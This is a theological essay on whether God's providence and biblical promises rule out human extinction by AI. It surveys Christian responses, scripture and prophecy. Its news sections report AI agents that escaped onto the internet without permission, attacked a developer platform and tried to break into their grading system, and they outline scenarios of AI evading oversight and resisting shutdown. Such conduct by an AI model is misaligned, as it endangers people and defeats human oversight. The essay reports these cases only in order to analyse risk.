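# Divine providence, the promised end and the risk of human extinction from AI

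## Why does belief in God bear on whether AI could end humanity?

Christianity, Judaism and Islam teach that God governs the world and will bring its history to an end of his own choosing. Some people who build artificial intelligence think there is a serious chance that it will kill every human being, perhaps within ten years. A believer who takes both claims seriously has to work out how they fit together. Does God's government of history make human extinction impossible, make it merely unlikely, or leave it as likely as these developers think? And what should believers do about the risk?

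British evangelicals took up these questions in September 2026. For *AI takeover*, published in Evangelicals Now on 15 September, the reporter Milla Ling-Davies asked five Christians from science and ministry about a series of alarming statements from the AI industry. Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned from Anthropic and accused both firms of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act on human goals and values), replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, though he rated the risk from existing models as low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, 2026). A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole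 industry to slow down.

An incident in July had made all this easier to believe. According to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026), OpenAI's internal agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had reached the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Evangelicals Now reported that by mid-September, 70 British MPs and peers were asking the prime minister to seek an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans in every area.

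The five Christians disagreed with one another for quite different kinds of reason. Gavin Merrifield, General Secretary of Christians in Science, said he was "a little cynical" about companies that became cautious just as their investments began to look shaky. This doubt about motives has some force against executives but much less against Coxon, who gave up his job. Merrifield also pointed out that people outside the companies had been urging caution for years, which if anything supports the warnings, and he granted that AI "potentially endangers much".

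John Wyatt, a research scientist with the AI Christian Partnership, called extinction "overblown" but expected that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of malicious people. This is a technical judgement, and he gave no argument for it in the article. David Watts, a biophysicist and materials scientist, argued that superintelligence could completely replace humanity only by using robots, which need electricity, whereas humans have lived without it for most of their history. He added that rival factions of superintelligent robots would probably fight and destroy one another. Both arguments are weak, because an AI that released a lethal disease would not have to outlast its victims, and a war between superintelligent factions would probably endanger humans too. Watts also made a philosophical objection, that belief in the inevitability of superintelligence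 rests on materialism, the view that only matter exists. But Hubinger's warning requires only that superintelligence be possible, and software can do harm whether or not materialists are right about minds.

The two ministers argued from theology. David Wilkinson, who is also an astrophysicist at Durham University, and Mike Jackson, a Baptist, both cited the Tower of Babel, the Genesis story in which people try to build a tower to heaven and God scatters them. Wilkinson took from it a lesson about human nature, that people use technology to find security apart from God, so they should be cautious with AI and distrust both the salesmen and the prophets of Armageddon. That lesson does not rule out extinction, but Jackson found hope in the same story as a reminder of "God's continuing plans for humanity". He came closest to saying that God will not let the human story end here, though he did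 not say so outright, and neither did the other four in their comments on the threat itself.

Dan Wells, writing for the British Christian charity CARE in *Is AI the end of the world?*, holds that the world will end only when God decides, and that AI will not be the means. The question has also come up in American churches. Ross recounts in *Is AI going to kill us?* (2026) that in October the editor of a newspaper for the Churches of Christ asked a ministry technologist whether AI was going to kill us all.

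### How AI could kill everyone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei names two dangers to life, which are that people could use AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and that they could lose control of it. He argues that loss of control has become a more pressing worry because AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and this could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the result. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls concluding in 2023 that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. Such a machine could be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from its makers' goals. In the scenarios that Scribner (2026) sets out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a misaligned machine evades oversight, copies itself, resists attempts to shut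 it down, and then helps to make biological weapons or cripples the infrastructure on which people depend. An AI could be this dangerous without hating anyone. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the whole planet, including its people, as raw material. Hubinger's estimate rests partly on his view that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one.

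The vaguest part of the story is how an AI would get from misbehaving to killing everyone. Coxon himself admitted that specific scenarios are very hard to convey, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report. In the same report, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, dismisses the arguments as science fiction that helps the companies to recruit. The report also describes a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that AI could not at present bring about the use of nuclear weapons because of the safeguards around them, though this could change if militaries build AI into their decisions. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, objects to the paperclip story on the grounds that intelligence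 is not the same as power. He argues that anyone who wanted to cover the earth in factories would need planning permission and would end up in court. This is a fair reply to an AI that works through the proper channels, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without asking permission.

Nobody can calculate the odds of AI doom. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts them at 10% to 20% but calls any such figure a wild guess. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks AI doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Scribner also notes that they don't all mean the same event by "doom", which can refer to extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or loss of control over society. That ambiguity matters a good deal when discussing God's promises.

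### Providence and the last things

Providence is God's continuing care for and government of the world, beyond having created it. Eighteenth-century deists believed, roughly, in a creator without providence, who made the universe and then left it to run. Someone who forecasts the effects of AI without reference to God treats the outcome as depending on engineers, companies, governments and luck. A believer in providence thinks it also depends on God, who has unlimited power and purposes that he has partly made known.

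Eschatology is religious teaching about the last things, including the end of history, judgment and the world to come. For Christians, its central event is Christ's return at the end of history, called the Parousia (Greek for "presence" or "arrival"). Christians agree that Christ will return but disagree about what will happen before he does. Most of the disagreement is about how to interpret chapter 20 of the Book of Revelation, which describes a thousand-year reign of Christ, known as the millennium.

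Premillennialists believe that Christ will return before the millennium and then reign on earth. They generally expect the world to get worse until then, ending in a time of terrible suffering called the tribulation. Many American evangelicals also believe that Christ will first take believers out of the world, in the rapture, and that the tribulation will fall on those who remain.

Amillennialists read the thousand years as a symbol of the present age, in which Christ already reigns from heaven. They expect good and evil to continue side by side until he returns, with no golden age on earth first. Many also expect a last surge of evil shortly before his return. Augustine gave this reading its classic form in the fifth century, and it has since been the usual one among Catholics, Lutherans and many Reformed Protestants.

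Postmillennialists believe Christ will return after the millennium, which they understand as a long era when Christianity spreads until most of the world lives by it, in peace and prosperity. They expect the world to improve overall, despite setbacks, possibly over many centuries. The American theologian Jonathan Edwards held a view of this kind.

On all three views, people are alive on earth when Christ returns. The views differ on how much can go wrong before then. A premillennialist can fairly easily fit an AI disaster that kills billions into the expected course of events, and may even take it as a sign that his return is near. An amillennialist has no particular reason to expect such a disaster or to rule it out. For a postmillennialist, a disaster on that scale in the next ten years would be a huge setback to a process that is still mostly unfinished, and extinction would refute the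 view.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

Extinction before the promised end would mean that every human being dies before Christ returns and the earth goes on without people. Of the events people call "the end of the world", this is the one that a divine promise of human survival would rule out.

A catastrophe that left even a few survivors would not break a promise that humanity will last until the end. If an engineered disease killed 99% of the roughly eight billion people alive, some eighty million would remain. In Genesis, Noah's flood leaves eight. Much of what the AI companies warn about is a catastrophe of this kind or something milder. The most specific forecast in Amodei's essay is of a dreadful event that almost everyone would survive. He writes that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those in the July incident, but more capable, could take over the internet and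 cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The replacement of humans by machines, which Watts had in mind, can happen in two ways. Machines might take control of the world while people live on without any say in it. Researchers would count this as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, though not as extinction, because the term existential risk also covers the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Or machines might carry on some sort of civilisation after the last human had died. That would be extinction, whatever the machines went on to achieve, and it is hard to see how they could inherit a promise that God made to human beings.

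Then there is an end brought about by God. In the usual Christian account Christ returns, the dead rise, God judges them and he makes heaven and earth new. Ordinary history stops, but humanity does not die out, since the whole point is that people live again. Confusing this with an AI apocalypse does practical harm: someone who thinks that the machines are bringing in the biblical end may feel that to resist them is to resist God. Wells keeps the two apart. The end will come by God's command, he writes, and not "through the medium of AI". (Whether God might use a disaster of human making for his own purposes is a harder question, and it depends on how providence works.)

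### An argument in two steps

The argument that many believers find natural, and that needs testing, goes like this:

1. God has promised that humanity will last until the end he has appointed, so AI cannot cause human extinction.

2. Therefore believers need not work to prevent it.

The promise of survival is this report's name for the guarantee in step 1. People disagree about whether the Bible contains such a promise, citing texts such as God's covenant with Noah after the flood. A believer who thinks it does has a reason to lower her estimate of the risk from AI. Suppose she accepts Hubinger's figure and thinks that, if God has made no such promise, AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If she is certain of the promise, her estimate falls to zero. If she is 80% confident that God made it and that she has understood it correctly, there is a 20% chance that she is wrong, and a tenth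 of that is 2%. With eight billion people alive, a 2% risk is still an expected loss of 160 million lives. So step 2 does not follow unless she is almost certain of the promise.

Even a believer who is certain that God will not let humanity go extinct has reason to want protection from AI. A promise that some people will survive doesn't guarantee that most will, and it doesn't lower the chance of a catastrophe that stops short of extinction. It may even raise that chance, because if an AI would otherwise have killed everyone and God ensures that a remnant lives, the result is still a catastrophe. The safeguards that would prevent extinction (secure laboratories, tests for misalignment, limits on the pace of development) are largely the same ones that would prevent the deaths of billions, so someone with no fear of extinction has nearly as much reason to want them.

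Wells, a Christian, accepts the first step and rejects the second. He tells his readers that they need not fear an accidental apocalypse from mismanaged AI, because God is in charge of history from beginning to end. He also wants safeguards in AI systems, because people are sinful and turn their tools to destructive ends. Christians know this about themselves, he argues, so they ought to be the last to adopt a powerful technology blindly. The two positions are consistent, since God has not promised to prevent the harms Wells wants to guard against.

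Wells's account of where the danger comes from is less convincing. He locates it in the human heart rather than in any rogue supercomputer, and he cites a 2023 remark that no AI of the day was evil or a genius. The agents in the July incident attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their work. One can still trace this to haste or greed in the people who built them, but guardrails against wicked users would not have stopped it. A Christian who wants safeguards for Wells's reasons therefore has to want protection from the machines as well.

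The first step concerns what will happen, and the second concerns what people should do. To get from the first to the second, a believer needs to add either the premise that nothing short of extinction is worth preventing, which hardly anyone would defend, or the premise that God will keep his promise whatever people do. Many who believe in providence would reject the latter too, because they think God ordinarily keeps his promises through what people do. Someone can also take the second step without the first. An atheist who agrees with LeCun may, for reasons unrelated to God's promises, see no need to work against extinction from AI.

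## Do biblical promises rule out extinction by human hands?

Christians who think that God has ruled out human extinction usually cite particular passages of the Bible. Joseph Mattera collects several of them in *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026), an opinion piece published in The Christian Post while Anthropic's September warnings were in the news. He first argues that because the earth belongs to God, no company, government or AI has the moral authority to decide whether the human race continues. But lacking the moral authority to do something doesn't prevent anyone from doing it, as murder shows.

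Mattera next takes Babel as a precedent, since humanity united around a project that threatened God's purposes and God stopped it. The two ministers who discussed the same story with Evangelicals Now mainly took it as a warning about overreach. The story shows that God can step in, but not that he always will, and the builders of the tower were in no danger of dying out. Mattera also cites Ephesians 1:9–10, on God's plan to unite all things in Christ, and the last chapters of Revelation, which end with a renewed creation, not with machines ruling over ruins. These passages are about how history ends, and they could still come true if AI killed everyone and God then raised the dead, so they don't guarantee that anyone will live to see the end.

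Mattera's case therefore rests mainly on Matthew 24:22, where Jesus speaks of days so terrible that nobody would survive them if God did not cut them short. Mattera infers from this that God sets limits to catastrophe, though he grants that people can cause "enormous devastation" within those limits.

Reedy (2023), in *Christianity Versus Effective Altruism*, makes the bolder claim that the Bible "rejects the premise of existential risk". This is one of his four reasons why Christians should reject much of effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many of the movement's supporters work on threats to humanity's survival. Reedy quotes 2 Peter 3:7, according to which God is keeping the present heavens and earth for fire on the day of judgment, and concludes that God, not humanity, will bring the world to an end.

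JD Bauman, who directs a community of Christian effective altruists, replied in a comment the same day. He objected to Reedy's description of the movement as utilitarian, but said that he too trusts God to preserve the future of the earth, while doing what he can to help stop its destruction by nuclear war or climate change. So the two men disagree more about what Christians should do than about what God will do.

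The case for a promise of survival rests mainly on six biblical passages and a line of the creed. The table shows what each would guarantee if taken at face value and applied to the future. Several of these readings are disputed.

| Text | Who speaks, and to whom | What it excludes | How long it lasts | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis 8:21–22 | God, to himself | God destroying all living creatures again; an end to the seasons | While the earth endures | Living creatures, with no number |
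| Genesis 9:11 | God, to Noah and his sons | A flood that destroys all life | No end given | Living creatures, with no number |
| Matthew 16:18 | Jesus, to Peter | Death or evil defeating the church, by any means | No end given | The church, at any size |
| Matthew 24:22 | Jesus, to his disciples | The death of everyone in one period of suffering | That period only | Some people, for the sake of "the elect" |
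| 1 Thessalonians 4:17 | Paul, to a church in Greece | The death of all believers before Christ returns, by any means | Until Christ returns | Some believers |
| 2 Peter 3:7 | The letter's writer, to fellow Christians | An end to the earth before the day of judgment | Until the day of judgment | The heavens and the earth |
| "The living and the dead" | The church, confessing its faith | The death of everyone before Christ returns, by any means | Until Christ returns | Some people |

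### Promises about the flood and the earth

An American congressman applied the Genesis texts to climate change long before anyone applied them to AI. On 25 March 2009, at a hearing on adapting to a warmer world, John Shimkus, an Illinois Republican, read out Genesis 8:21–22 and a verse from Matthew 24 about angels gathering God's chosen people. "Man will not destroy this earth," he said, adding that the earth will end only when God declares that its time is over. The transcript is in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Preparing for Climate Change* (2012). DeSmog's *God Will Not Allow Global Warming Proclaims Rep. John Shimkus* (2010) reports that he reaffirmed these views in November 2010 while seeking to chair the full committee.

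DeSmog presents this belief as his reason for opposing limits on carbon emissions. He gave other reasons in the same statement, arguing that the air probably held ten times as much carbon dioxide in the dinosaurs' time as it does now, and that earlier clean-air laws had closed mines in his state.

Hardly any of the harms discussed that day would have broken God's promise. The chairman, Edward Markey, had just warned that the Maldives could go under the sea and that 250 million Africans might face water shortages by 2020, but both could happen while summers and winters continued.

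The larger difficulty is that the promise in Genesis 8:21 binds God. He undertakes never again to destroy all living creatures as he has just done, and he does so while remarking that the human heart is evil from childhood. He doesn't undertake to stop people from acting on that evil. A few verses later, in Genesis 9:5–6, he lays down a penalty for murder, which suggests that he expects people to go on killing one another. Shimkus's conclusion about what man will not do doesn't follow from a promise about what God will not do. Genesis 9:11 is narrower still, since it mentions only the waters of a flood, and an engineered virus is not a flood. (Rabbis have long argued over whether this oath leaves room for destruction by other means.)

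Genesis 8:22 gives the advocates a stronger argument. God promises that seedtime and harvest will not cease as long as the earth endures, and both require people. Read strictly, that would mean that humanity lasts as long as the planet does. But the verse lists seedtime and harvest with cold and heat, summer and winter, and day and night. It more likely means that the seasons will keep their order, which is the assurance Noah's family would most want after the flood.

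Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, likewise doubts that the promise to Noah should give Christians much confidence. He is also unpersuaded by the argument that God would not let creatures made in his image perish, since God already permits so much misery. Riedener thinks that the Bible, if anything, makes extinction by human hands seem a real possibility, and he cites Revelation 20, where the nations gather for battle shortly before earth and heaven vanish. The chapter is a poor example, because fire from heaven, not human violence, destroys the armies, and nothing suggests that the saints they were besieging die with them.

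In 2 Peter 3:7, the verse Reedy cites, God keeps the heavens and the earth until the day of judgment. He could still do this if AI had killed everyone. To rule out extinction, Reedy needs the further premise that God would not keep the earth going without its people. That is plausible, since the purpose of keeping it is to judge people, but God can also judge people who have died. Reedy adds that scripture is unconcerned with the possibility that humanity will destroy itself. This is weak evidence, because nobody in the ancient world had the means to kill everyone, so the biblical writers would probably have been silent on the matter whether or not God meant to allow it.

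### The days that God cuts short

Matthew 24:22 is more promising, because in it Jesus speaks directly of everyone dying. Two American churches with a common origin, the United Church of God and the Church of God, a Worldwide Association, base their answer to AI on this verse. In the United Church of God's *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Mankind?*, written soon after a computer program beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, Steven Britt argues that people will gain the power to annihilate themselves but that God will not let them wipe themselves out. Britt also cites Babel, but for nearly the opposite purpose to Mattera's. In that story God says that nothing the builders propose will be beyond them, and Britt infers that even the nightmarish AIs of science fiction will one day be possible.

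Tim Groves, a deacon, takes a similar view in Life, Hope & Truth's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, published on the other church's website in November 2026. He allows that AI could kill millions, but he expects human beings to do most of the damage at the end, when a political leader and a religious leader whom he finds in Revelation 13 bring about a global war. Christ, he says, will then return and stop it. In an older article on the same site, *Will Humans Go Extinct?*, Mike Bennett writes that Christians can help to avert extinction by praying for Christ's return. He draws this from Jesus's statement that God will cut the days short for the sake of the elect.

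On this reading, Jesus is predicting near-extinction in this verse as much as he is promising rescue. Someone who accepts this reading should therefore be more confident than most secular forecasters that an appalling catastrophe is coming, and has no particular reason to think that AI will not contribute to it.

But it is far from clear that Jesus was talking about our future. John Chrysostom, who became archbishop of Constantinople in 398, said in a homily that Jesus meant Rome's war against the Jews, in which the Romans destroyed Jerusalem in AD 70, and that "no flesh" means no Jewish flesh. Some modern scholars, including R. T. France, also think this part of the chapter refers to the fall of Jerusalem. The nearby verses support them. Jesus tells people in Judea to flee to the mountains and to pray that they won't have to flee in winter or on a Sabbath, which would be useless advice if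 everyone on the planet were about to die but makes sense in a regional war.

However, Jesus calls the suffering worse than any before or after it. He also says the Son of Man will come on the clouds "immediately after" it, which most Christians think has not happened yet. Many interpreters conclude that he was speaking about both Jerusalem and the end of the world.

If Chrysostom is right, God has already kept this promise and it offers no protection from AI. Mattera tries to avoid the dispute by saying that the principle holds on any interpretation. Perhaps it does, but then the fall of Jerusalem is an example of the limits God sets. The ancient historian Josephus wrote that 1.1 million people died in the siege. Modern historians think this figure is far too high, but none doubts that the slaughter was terrible.

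### Christ returns to living people

A better argument does not rely on Matthew 24, and Peter McLaughlin, an atheist who grew up Catholic, has put it most clearly. In 2022 a Catholic priest working on a doctorate in theology at Durham University posted an essay, *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk*, on an online forum for effective altruists. He argued that Christians can no longer presume that humanity will last until God's appointed end. McLaughlin replied that nobody could accept this and remain an orthodox Christian.

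He argues that humanity will not die out before Christ returns. In the Apostles' and Nicene Creeds, Christians confess that Christ will come to judge the living and the dead. Paul tells the Thessalonians that on that day those "who are alive, who are left" will rise to meet the Lord together with the dead. Jesus promises that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church. So when Christ returns there will be living people, and a church among them, and there would be neither if everyone had already died.

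This is much stronger than anything in Genesis. It covers every means of destruction, including AI, because it concerns who will be there at the end, not what might kill them. It also rests on a belief that Christians cannot give up as easily as they could change their minds about seedtime and harvest. McLaughlin points out that the return of Christ, along with the atonement and the resurrection, defines what it means to be a Christian.

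One might object that God wants every individual to be saved and yet lets some refuse, so he might let the species fail as well. McLaughlin answers that the two cases differ in what God has revealed. Jesus teaches in his parables that some people will be lost. Nowhere does scripture reveal that humanity might be gone before Christ comes back, and on this subject God has declared what will happen, where in the other case he only hopes. (This assumes that the declaration carries no unstated conditions. How God could guarantee the outcome and leave people free is a further problem.)

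McLaughlin makes each of the three texts sound a little firmer than it is. In *The Enchiridion*, Augustine allows two interpretations of the creed's phrase "the living and the dead". "The living" may be the people still alive when Christ returns, or the righteous, in which case "the dead" are the unrighteous. He offered the same choice to people preparing for baptism in *On the Creed*. On the second interpretation, everyone could have died and risen again before being judged, so the creed would be compatible with extinction.

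The promise about the church is open to a similar doubt. "The gates of Hades" was a common ancient expression for death. Jesus may mean that the church will never die out, which is the usual Catholic understanding, or that death will not hold its members forever, because God will raise them. Only the first reading requires the church to have members on earth throughout history.

Paul's words are harder to reconcile with human extinction. He contrasts the living with believers who have "fallen asleep", so he can't be using "alive" to mean righteous. In that passage he may have assumed that there would be survivors rather than promised it. His purpose was to comfort people who feared that their dead friends would miss Christ's return, and many scholars infer from his phrase "we who are alive" that he expected to see it himself. But in 1 Corinthians 15:51 he asserts that some people will survive,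 announcing as a revealed mystery that not all will "sleep". A Christian who trusts Paul about the last things therefore has good reason to accept McLaughlin's conclusion, though perhaps not with the near-certainty needed to ignore the risk.

Someone who accepts McLaughlin's argument still doesn't know how God will keep his word. He might prevent the catastrophe, or let it happen and have Christ return while a few people are still alive, roughly as the Church of God writers expect. An AI could release a disease that was certain to kill everyone, and Christ could return the day before the last death. McLaughlin's conclusion would be true, because humanity would not have died out before Christ's return, but the disease would still have killed almost everyone. A forecaster who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone could convert to Christianity, accept every step of the argument, and still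 think there was a 10% chance of an attack that would kill everyone unless God intervened.

The priest asks what grounds believers have to presume that human self-destruction would trigger Christ's return, and he denies that the end of history is a "safety net in case of man-made calamity". No text explicitly promises such a return, except perhaps Matthew 24:22. But someone who agrees with McLaughlin that people must be alive when Christ returns doesn't need such a text. If a disaster were about to kill the last people, either God would stop it or Christ would return first. The priest avoids this conclusion only by giving up McLaughlin's premise and accepting that humanity could bring itself to an end.

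Catholics have another reason to doubt that Christ would return whenever humanity came close to extinction. An article in the Catholic Review lists three things that must happen first. Suffering and loss of faith must become worse than ever before, Christians must carry their message to every part of the world, and the Jewish people must accept Jesus as the Christ. If these still lie ahead, humanity, including some Jews, must survive long enough for them to happen. That gives the promise more substance but not much more comfort, since one of the three is itself a catastrophe. The article also quotes the Catholic Catechism's teaching that Christ could come at any moment, so the three might follow one another very quickly.

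### How few survivors would be enough

None of these texts sets a minimum number of survivors. If an engineered disease killed 99.99% of the world's 8.3 billion people, about 830,000 would remain, roughly the population of San Francisco. If it struck people of all religions equally, more than 200,000 of the survivors would be Christians, enough for Christ to find living people and a church when he returned. The seasons would continue and there would have been no flood, so God would have broken none of the promises in the table.

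The texts would permit a catastrophe that left only a few Christians alive. Jesus says in Matthew 18:20 that he is present wherever two or three gather in his name. If only three people remained in the church, the gates of Hades would still not have prevailed against it.

The promise could therefore make almost no difference to the expected number of deaths. If we take Hubinger's estimate as exactly 10%, the expected toll from extinction without any promise is 830 million. If in the worst case God would keep 830,000 people alive and do nothing else, the expected toll falls to 829,917,000, a reduction of one part in ten thousand. The promise matters far more to someone who also cares about people not yet born, because 830,000 survivors might repopulate the earth if Christ did not return soon afterwards.

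Many Christians expect God to be much more merciful than these promises require. But they are then relying on his character rather than the promises, and they have to reconcile that expectation with what he has already allowed, including the Black Death, which killed at least a third of the people of Europe.

### Humanity's record so far

Some Christians appeal to history as well as scripture. Compelling Truth's *Should Christians be scared of AI?*, from the American organisation Got Questions Ministries, invites readers to take courage from how God "has kept humanity from destroying itself despite its evil bent". The article adds that people have caused great damage, for example with nuclear bombs, and that great harm may still lie ahead.

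The obvious objection to treating humanity's survival as evidence that God guarantees it is that people could only ever observe survival. If humanity had destroyed itself in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, nobody would be left to look back on it. Anyone who can look back will find that humanity has survived so far, whether God guaranteed it or people were lucky.

This objection is sound, but it doesn't completely defeat the argument. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The man could not have observed his own death, yet he would be right to suspect that they had missed on purpose, because his survival would otherwise have been so unlikely. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how unlikely humanity's survival would have been without a guarantee from God.

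Humanity's survival so far was probably not very unlikely, even without a divine guarantee. For nearly all of history people had no means of killing everyone, so survival through those centuries is hardly evidence of a guarantee. Suppose a woman is 50% confident that God guarantees human survival, and thinks that without the guarantee humanity had an 80% chance of getting from 1945 to today. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, survival should raise her confidence to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%. If she thinks the chance was 99%, her confidence should rise only to 50.3%. The 99% figure may be nearer the truth, because even a full nuclear war might have left survivors.

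Wohlever Sánchez notes in *Christianity & Existential Risk* that the world has come close to nuclear war many times, and he partly credits humanity's survival to people who built systems to catch careless mistakes. People have also caught mistakes made by the systems. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A Christian may well believe that God was at work in Petrov's judgment. If so, God protected humanity through a careful man at his post, and the episode is no reason to expect the same protection where nobody is keeping watch.

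## Are scripture's warnings of doom predictions or conditions?

The Church of God writers who expect Christ to rescue humanity at the last moment also expect the catastrophe he will rescue it from, because they read the Bible's warnings as forecasts. If they are right, nobody can prevent that catastrophe, even by slowing AI down. But some biblical prophets announced disasters that did not come when they said, and the biblical writers still treat them as true prophets. Their announcements were conditional prophecies, whose outcome depended on how the hearers responded, whether or not the prophet said so.

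### Two cities that God spared

In the US Catholic bishops' translation (USCCB, *Jonah, Chapter 3*), the prophet's whole message is "Forty days more and Nineveh shall be overthrown." He mentions no condition. The people believe him and fast, and their king orders everyone to give up violence and has even the cattle and sheep fast and wear sackcloth. The king has no assurance that this will help. He asks "Who knows?" and suggests that God may relent. God sees that the people have changed and spares the city.

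Jonah is furious. In the next chapter he tells God that he ran away from the job in the first place because he knew God was merciful and would let the city off. (The rabbis of the Talmud noticed that the Hebrew verb for "overthrown" can also mean "turned around", in which case Jonah's words came true in a way he had not intended.)

God states the general rule in Jeremiah 18:7–10, after the prophet has watched a potter reshape a spoiled pot. If God threatens to destroy a nation and it turns from evil, he will relent. If he promises to build a nation up and it does evil, he will take back the good he intended.

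A precedent of this kind later helped save Jeremiah's life. When he warned that God would destroy the Temple in Jerusalem, priests and rival prophets demanded his execution. Some elders then recalled that, about a century earlier, Micah had said Jerusalem would become a heap of ruins (Jeremiah 26:18–19). They said King Hezekiah had spared Micah and begged God for mercy, and God had relented.

Neither reprieve was permanent. Babylon and its allies destroyed Nineveh in 612 BC, and Babylon destroyed Jerusalem about 25 years later. Similarly, a pause in AI development might avert a disaster only while the pause lasted.

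Moses says in Deuteronomy 18:22 that if what a prophet announces in God's name does not happen, God did not send the message. Two verses earlier, he sets the penalty for a false prophet at death. By this test, Jonah and Micah were both false prophets. The test is also useless to the people who most need it, because a Ninevite who waited forty days to see whether Jonah was right would have found out too late to act.

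### How a prophet can be right about what never happens

Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher and jurist, resolves the conflict by applying the test only to promises of good. He writes in *Foundations of the Torah* 10:4 that a failed prediction of death, famine or war does not discredit a prophet. God may have forgiven the people, as he forgave Nineveh, or postponed the punishment, as he did for Hezekiah. Isaiah told Hezekiah, who was ill, that he would die, but Hezekiah prayed and lived another fifteen years. But a prophet who promises something good that fails to happen is certainly false, Maimonides argues, because God never takes back a good decree, even a conditional one.

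Maimonides finds this rule in Jeremiah's quarrel with Hananiah, who told the people that their troubles with Babylon would end within two years. Jeremiah answered that people can recognise a prophet of peace only when his words come true. Jonathan Sacks, a former British chief rabbi, takes the same view in the Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *Testing Prophecy* and adds, "If a prophecy comes true it has failed." He must mean prophecies of disaster, since under Maimonides's rule a prophet whose promise of good does not come true is a fraud.

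Jeremiah 18:9–10 conflicts with the rule, because God says there that he will take back promised good from a nation that does evil. Maimonides gives a partial answer in another work, reported in the notes to *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 10* (the same chapter under its Hebrew name). A private promise from God can lapse. Jacob feared his brother Esau despite God's promise to be with him, because he thought his sins might have forfeited it. But God always keeps a promise that a prophet has announced in public, since otherwise any false prophet could explain away a failure by saying that the people had not deserved the blessing. This is a good reason to want such a rule, but it does not explain what God was telling Jeremiah.

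Some versions of the chapter also contain an exception, in which God broke his promise that the righteous would not die with the wicked when Jerusalem fell. According to the notes, the sentence is missing from the authoritative manuscripts, and a later commentator probably added it. But the story comes from the Talmud, and it is uncomfortably close to the present subject, because God let the righteous die for doing nothing to correct the people who were bringing on the catastrophe.

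In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas solved the problem differently. He argues in his *Summa Theologiae* (*Part 2-2, Question 171*) that a true prophecy cannot be false, because the prophet learns it from God as a pupil learns from a teacher, and God makes no mistakes. But God knows both how things will turn out and where present causes are leading, which other causes may still change. Sometimes he shows a prophet only the second. Isaiah's words to Hezekiah meant that the king's bodily condition was leading to death, and Jonah's meant that Nineveh deserved destruction for its conduct. Both statements were true when the prophets made them. *The Veracity of Prophecy and Christ's Knowledge* (Gaine, 2016) compares this to a doctor's prognosis, which can be a correct reading of the symptoms even if a new drug then cures the patient.

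In *The Division of Prophecy*, a later question of the *Summa*, Aquinas calls statements of this kind prophecies of threat. He contrasts them with prophecies of foreknowledge, about what people will freely do, and prophecies of predestination, about what God himself will do, both of which always come true. He classes promises with threats because they are true in the same way, though he thinks God is readier to soften a punishment than to withdraw a benefit. His view is closer to Jeremiah's than to Maimonides's.

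### What becomes of a promise of survival

If Jeremiah's rule covers God's promises to the whole human race, people could forfeit their survival by doing evil, and recklessly building a machine that might kill everyone could well count as such evil. However, God states the rule for nations and kingdoms. God also remarked on human evil when he made his promise after the flood, so that promise can hardly depend on people being good. Jeremiah also treats some promises as fixed. In Jeremiah 31:35–36, God says that Israel will stop being a nation only if the sun, moon and stars abandon their order.

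On Maimonides's view, people can rely on a publicly announced promise of survival whatever they do. But this doesn't extend what the promise covers, so God's oath to Noah would still cover only floods. (The oath may not even have been public, although Noah's family were the only people left to hear it.) A Christian who adopted Maimonides's rule would get the most comforting combination available, because the disasters that Jesus foretells in Matthew 24 might never happen, while Paul's assurance that some people will live to see Christ return would still hold.

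For Aquinas, the answer depends on whether God showed Paul what would actually happen or only where things were heading. Christ's return is something God will do himself, so nothing people do can cancel it. Whether anyone is alive to see it depends partly on human choices, but that is certain too if Paul was shown the actual outcome. Paul's wording does not settle which he was shown, since Isaiah told Hezekiah flatly that he would die, and Hezekiah recovered. McLaughlin's argument that humanity must last until Christ returns is therefore a little less secure than it looks, though a Christian may reasonably think that God would not reveal the end of all history as a mere tendency.

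### Is the date of Christ's return conditional?

Jesus told his followers that some of them would still be alive when God's kingdom came with power (Mark 9:1), and that their generation would not pass away before "all these things" had taken place (Mark 13:30). They died, and he has not returned. The biblical scholar N. T. Wright answers that these sayings were about the fall of Jerusalem and Christ's enthronement in heaven. Hays rejects this reading in *Was Jesus Wrong About the Eschaton?*, the introduction to *When the Son of Man Didn't Come* (2016). He and his four co-authors agree with more sceptical historians that Jesus expected the last judgment within a few decades. But they think his prophecy was conditional, like Jonah's, and that God put off the end because people did not respond as Jesus had asked.

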